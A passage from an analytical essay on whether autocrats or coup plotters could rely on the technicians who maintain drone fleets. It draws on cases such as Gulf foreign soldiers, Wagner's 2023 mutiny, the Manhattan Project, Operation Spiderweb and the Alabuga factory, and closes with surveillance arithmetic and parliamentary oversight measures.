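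Quinlivan calculated how large a security force a ruler could raise from his own community alone. The United States has slightly more than two police officers per 1,000 residents, but a government that has to keep order by force may need 20, as in Northern Ireland during its conflict. Syria's Alawites, the sect of the ruling Assad family, were 12 percent of the population, and men aged 20 to 39 were 11.4 percent of all Syrians. If every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have supplied only 13.7 members per 1,000 Syrians.

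Machines reduce the number of outsiders a ruler needs. Saddam Hussein's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraqis, according to Quinlivan, or some 22,000 people when he wrote. About 3,000 of them would have been men aged 20 to 39. Policing Iraq with 20 people per 1,000 residents would have taken around 440,000, so Saddam needed many outsiders. But the support crew estimated earlier for a hundred heavy drones, roughly 420 to 1,700 people, could all have come from the tribe. Few of those 3,000 men could have traced a fault in a circuit board, though, and a ruler can't choose which of his relatives have an aptitude for electronics.

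Foreigners give a ruler a much larger pool to recruit from. *The dictator's legionnaires* (Mehrl and Escribà-Folch, 2023) found that, from 1946 to 2010, dictatorships with foreigners in their armed forces faced a lower risk of both coups and mass uprisings. A foreign recruit owes his job to the ruler, has few friends among the population, and would be an easy target for revenge if the ruler fell. Foreigners also make it harder for officers to organise a plot. The correlation may exaggerate the effect, because the rich Gulf monarchies that hire many foreigners can also afford to keep their own citizens content. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, using data on coups in the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, argues that coup-proofing in general gives rulers more time but leaves the risk of a coup high.

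Bahrain is a well-documented modern case. A Sunni royal family rules a mostly Shia population and largely keeps Shia out of the security forces. Barany, who carried out over 150 interviews in the region, reports in *Foreign Contract Soldiers in the Gulf* (2020) that Bahrain employed 10,000 Pakistanis in its military, police and security agencies, and that Pakistanis made up 18 percent of its air force. During the 2011 uprising, the government sent mainly Pakistani personnel against the protesters. Al Jazeera's *Pakistani troops aid Bahrain's crackdown* (2011) describes recruitment in Pakistan that expanded the riot police and national guard by as much as half.

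The monarchy survived, with help from Saudi troops, so this was a success for the ruler. Barany found that foreign soldiers had caused Gulf rulers little trouble. His main exception is also from Bahrain, which dismissed and deported 180 Pakistanis in March 2013 for breaches of discipline. Outsiders have failed rulers much more badly elsewhere. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys from the steppe and raised them as soldiers because they had no local ties. In 1250 those soldiers, the Mamluks, killed the sultan and took over the state. Muammar Gaddafi recruited foreigners from the 1970s onwards, but rebels with NATO air support overthrew him in 2011.

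A support crew is less likely than the Mamluks were to seize power, because it has few weapons and no army of its own. The difficulty is finding foreign technicians with enough skill. Kuwait has a brigade of Bangladeshis that does only support work, including maintenance, and Bangladeshis put up tents and carried water for the United Arab Emirates' forces in Yemen. Barany describes most foreigners' jobs in Gulf armies as low-skilled. When Qatar ordered many sophisticated weapons after 2017, it was unclear who would operate them.

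A ruler also gains less by hiring foreign technicians to charge batteries than Bahrain gained by hiring foreign police to break up protests. A local riot policeman might meet his neighbours in the crowd, while a technician works away from it wherever he comes from.

### Contractors

Companies can supply the skills that relatives and migrant labourers lack. Their staff will usually work for any legal government that pays them, but may leave when the work becomes dangerous. In May 2021 the American manufacturer Lockheed Martin withdrew the technicians who maintained Iraq's F-16 fighters from Balad air base after militias repeatedly fired rockets at it.

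Contractors don't always leave, though. Thousands died in Iraq and Afghanistan after 2001, while others kept working. British contractors serviced Saudi Arabia's fighter jets throughout its war in Yemen, mostly at bases far from the fighting. A technician in a ruler's capital might be in much less danger than one at Balad, at least until the depots were shelled.

Almost any state could afford to pay so few technicians well. But a promise of pay is worth little if the ruler may lose power before payday, and technicians also have to consider what the next government would do to them. They therefore demand more money as the ruler's chances get worse. Like Singh's officers, they choose based on who they think will win.

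A contractor's home government can also order it to leave. The February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban required trainers, advisers and support contractors to leave Afghanistan along with the troops. The Afghan government, whose aircraft depended on the contractors, wasn't a party to it. John Sopko, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, warned in March 2021 that losing the contractors might do more damage than losing the troops, according to Dominguez's *Departure of foreign contractors from Afghanistan may be 'devastating' for ANDSF effectiveness*.

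The contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan left on orders from above, so they did not need to organise a strike. A ruler could lose his technicians the same way if their employer's government opposes him, but if that government supports him, the employer can keep them at work whatever they think of him.

The Wagner Group, a Russian private army often cited as an example of unreliable contractors, is a poor match for a support crew. Wagner fought for months for the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in 2022 and 2023, and its owner, Yevgeny Prigozhin, said 20,000 of his men died there. About half were prisoners, whom he had promised a pardon after six months and threatened with death if they ran away. So Wagner got its men to make sacrifices, though not through pay alone.

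This went wrong for Vladimir Putin because these men had their own commander, Prigozhin. In June 2023 the defence ministry ordered fighters like Wagner's to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have ended Prigozhin's independence. On 24 June his men occupied the army's headquarters in the southern city of Rostov and drove towards Moscow, shooting down several military aircraft on the way. Most of the soldiers and police along the route let them pass. Prigozhin's men stopped about 200 kilometres short of the capital after Belarus's president negotiated a deal, and Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later. Putin said afterwards that the state had fully financed Wagner, spending more than 86 billion roubles on it in a year.

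Maintenance contractors have no tanks, so they couldn't stage an armed mutiny like Wagner's march toward Moscow in 2023. But a ruler who distrusts his technicians needs guards to watch them. Guards hired from a private army could mutiny as Wagner did, and if he uses regular troops, he again depends on soldiers who might disobey him, which he bought the machines to avoid.

### Keeping workers in the dark

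The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was the most famous attempt at compartmentalization. Managers told workers only what they needed to know and forbade them to discuss their jobs with anyone except certain supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Most workers did not learn what they had been making until the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

The project still had over 1,500 leaks of secret information, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), a summary of the project's official security history. Most were loose talk. Investigators also handled about 100 cases of suspected espionage and 200 of suspected sabotage. They missed some of the most serious leaks, including those by Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union and wasn't caught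 until after the war.

About 600,000 people worked on the project at some point, so there was roughly one known leak for every 400 workers. If each member of a secret support crew had the same chance of leaking, a crew of 50 would have a 12 percent chance of at least one leak, and a crew of 400 would have a 63 percent chance. A single leak seldom reveals a whole plan. But the official history attributes the workers' discretion mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front, and plotters would find it harder to appeal to those motives.

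Compartmentalization also gets in the way of difficult work. The scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory rebelled against it, and their director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly meetings to exchange ideas. A worker can charge a battery without knowing the mission, but has to know it to find out why a drone keeps losing its video. A ruler would therefore have the most trouble hiding the mission from the workers who are hardest to replace.

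Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb is a recent case with far fewer workers. According to DW, 117 drones attacked four Russian airfields on 1 June 2025. Lorries had carried them close to the bases inside prefabricated cabins. Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025) identified the five Russian lorry drivers, who had taken what looked like a routine haulage job. Two of them had spent two months repairing the lorries, for about $600 a month, before their first trip. One of the five died when his cargo exploded, and Russia arrested the other four. At least two face terrorism charges.

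President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the lorry drivers "didn't know anything", according to Ukrinform's *Zelensky on Spiderweb operation*. The drivers' families and colleagues agree, but they want the men freed. The drivers' behaviour is better evidence than these statements. Ukraine got the people who helped to organise the attack out of Russia, while the drivers stayed with their lorries. One of them, Mikhail Ryumin, was dozing in his cab when the drones took off, and he rang his wife in shock.

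At least one driver saw the drones beforehand. Vasyl Malyuk, the head of Ukraine's security service, said that an associate had accidentally opened a cabin's roof, according to Litnarovych's *Drunk Drivers, Near Exposure, and a Massive Strike*. The Wall Street Journal reported that the driver shifted the roof himself and then phoned the man who had hired him, according to RBC-Ukraine's summary, *WSJ uncovers new details of Ukraine's operation*. In both accounts, the organisers passed the drones off as equipment for tracking wild animals, and the driver believed them.

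Uninformed workers were also unreliable. Malyuk said that the operation lost about a month because drivers disappeared on drinking bouts over Easter and the May holidays. They did not know that the work was urgent. Ryumin's lorry broke down on the way, and according to his wife he was so fed up that he talked of quitting. A ruler whose depots depended on uninformed workers would have trouble keeping to a timetable.

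### The drone factory at Alabuga

Alabuga, an industrial zone in the Russian republic of Tatarstan, is a better guide to what happens once workers learn they were misled. It is the main factory for the Geran, Russia's version of the Shahed drone. When it ran short of workers, it raised salaries and also recruited teenagers and immigrants under false pretences, according to *Youth Exploited for Military Drone Production at the Alabuga Special Economic Zone* (Faragasso and Albright, 2024).

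Associated Press' *Africans recruited to work in Russia say they were duped* draws on interviews with about half a dozen African women recruited through a programme called Alabuga Start. Social media advertisements had offered a free plane ticket and a work-study programme in fields such as catering, and some of the women learned only on arrival that they would be building drones. Alabuga Start denies deceiving anyone but hasn't denied that some of its employees help to build drones, according to BBC's *African women tricked into making Russian drones* (2025). The denial isn't very convincing, because the women's accounts agree with leaked factory documents and several separate investigations.

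The deception ended on the first day of work, yet production kept growing. When the Associated Press investigated in 2024, the factory's target for the following year was 6,000 drones. *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga* (Cha and Kim, 2026) reports that it can now make more than 5,500 a month, eleven times that rate. One woman who assembled airframes said she cursed the day she started. Some women reportedly left, but others were far from home and had little money after the factory deducted their flights, rent and language lessons from their pay.

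Alabuga has since drawn on workers with even less choice. Cha and Kim write that North Korea rents out its citizens to the factory, controls whether they may leave and keeps most of their wages. *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that Russia had assigned up to 12,000 North Koreans there. The estimate comes from Russia's enemy and is an upper limit, but if it is even half right, Russia's drone production depends partly on workers whom the North Korean government could recall.

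Unwilling workers may also build worse drones. The Associated Press looked at about 2,000 Shahed attacks from late July 2024 and found that around 5 percent hit a discernible target, down from about 14 percent before July. David Albright, a former weapons inspector, suspected poor workmanship. But Ukraine's air defences had improved and Russia had begun to fly decoys without warheads, so these figures can't show how much the workers mattered.

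Alabuga is a factory, and factory work is easier to divide into simple steps than repair work. Albright said the foreign women mostly did the jobs "that don't require much skill". A ruler could probably fill the simplest jobs in a support crew the same way, but not the jobs that involve tracing faults.

### Once the machines are in use

Workers can stay ignorant only until somebody uses the machines. Ryumin knew what he had been carrying within seconds of the launch, and lorry drivers at a stop in Siberia threw stones at the drones as they came out of another trailer. By then the Ukrainians needed nothing more from the men who had delivered the drones. But a ruler who has just seized a capital needs the same workers to come back the next morning and recharge the drones, even though they have now seen them on the news.

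In the Turkish coup attempt of July 2016, some of the soldiers who blocked a bridge in Istanbul said afterwards that their officers had told them it was an exercise. They faced long prison sentences, so they had good reason to say this. Many of the soldiers on the bridge surrendered the next morning, after a night of confrontation with crowds and police. If the officers did lie, the lie got the soldiers onto the bridge but did not keep them there.

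Plotters who used an ordinary drone battalion wouldn't need a cover story, because an order to have every drone ready by Friday looks the same before a coup as before an inspection. The support crews already in post are therefore the easiest source of compliant labour for plotters inside the armed forces. Because plotters could use these crews, the history of foreign guards and deceived drivers is less important for the seizure of power.

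Once the plotters are in power, the technicians know what they are supporting and have a chance to refuse, but most of them may keep working. Some of the Manhattan Project's scientists understood from the start that they were building a bomb to use against Germany. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb of its own, only one of them, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left for reasons of conscience. The women at Alabuga kept working because leaving was difficult, and most of the mechanics in Myanmar and Syria kept working too.

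### Watching the workers

A ruler who can't keep his technicians ignorant can try to watch them. Recruits at Alabuga told the Associated Press that managers monitored their messages and encouraged them to inform on one another, and that the dormitories used facial recognition. Several workers still described all this to reporters, so the surveillance was far from complete.

AI could make surveillance more thorough by reading every message in every language and following every face on camera. Suppose 20 of a ruler's 1,000 technicians are planning a strike, and an AI system correctly identifies 90 percent of them but also wrongly suspects 5 percent of everyone else. It would name 67 people, 18 of whom are planning to strike. Guards could question all 67 in a day or two. The same system would wrongly suspect half a million people in a country of ten million, so this kind of surveillance works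 much better on a small workforce than on a whole population.

Checking the quality of their work is harder. If software records who prepared each drone, a ruler can look for technicians whose drones fail unusually often, but he needs enough flights to rule out bad luck. If the normal failure rate is *p* and one technician raises it by *d*, his record stands out by two standard deviations, a common threshold for suspicion, after about 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² drones. The table assumes that the technician prepares 15 drones a day.

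| Normal failure rate | Extra failures he causes | Drones before he stands out | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 in 100 | 96 | 6 |
| 4% | 1 in 100 | 1,536 | 102 |
| 50% | 4 in 100 | 625 | 42 |
| 50% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 667 |

In a city where nobody jams the drones, a technician who doubles their failure rate would come under suspicion within a week. One who spoils a single drone in a hundred could go unnoticed for months, but would do the ruler little harm. Jamming hides sabotage because so many drones fail anyway, so technicians could resist more easily when a ruler was fighting part of his own army, as with spare parts and software. The method would also flag about two in every hundred honest technicians by chance.

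Surveillance makes a strike harder to plan, but it does much less against one that has already begun. If the coup fails, the ruler's own records may even help prosecutors, because they will show who serviced which machine on which day. A technician who knows this has a reason to stop servicing the machines early.

### What oversight could reveal

Large workforces are hard to hide, even in a dictatorship at war. CSIS (2026) reports that analysts used satellite photographs to count 67 finished housing units at Alabuga, with room for around 20,000 workers. Leaked documents listed planned staff numbers, and recruiters advertised on social media. *Petty theft case exposes North Korean worker at key Russian drone facility* (Sokolin, 2026) reports that a North Korean at the plant stole a credit card and spent $133, and that court records from his trial revealed where he worked.

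Auditors in a democracy have much better access than that. They could compare the number of technicians, batteries and spare parts in each contract with the number of machines the armed forces have declared. If a ministry owns 2,000 small drones and a contractor is buying batteries and hiring staff for 10,000, somebody should ask why. Auditors could also check whom the contractor's staff report to, where they come from, and which foreign government could recall them. Quinlivan describes parallel armies that answer to the ruler through a separate chain of command, so a maintenance unit that reports to the president's office instead of the defence ministry deserves particular attention.

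Governments can also limit what armed units can do by restricting their supplies. Quinlivan writes that the Saudi air force has commonly restricted fuel for training flights, which keeps aircraft from flying far enough to threaten the regime. A parliament could similarly limit how many charged batteries and munitions units keep near the capital, although the units might then have too few to respond to a foreign attack.

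None of this would catch plotters who used an ordinary battalion with the usual number of technicians, because its accounts would look normal. Exposure also achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Some governments took steps to protect their citizens after investigators exposed Alabuga's recruiting, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Who is making Russia's drones*. But in November 2026 another investigation found the factory still luring African women with false offers, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia lures African women with fake career programs to build drones* (2026). A parliament can cancel a suspicious maintenance contract that it finds before a coup, but it may no longer exist afterwards.
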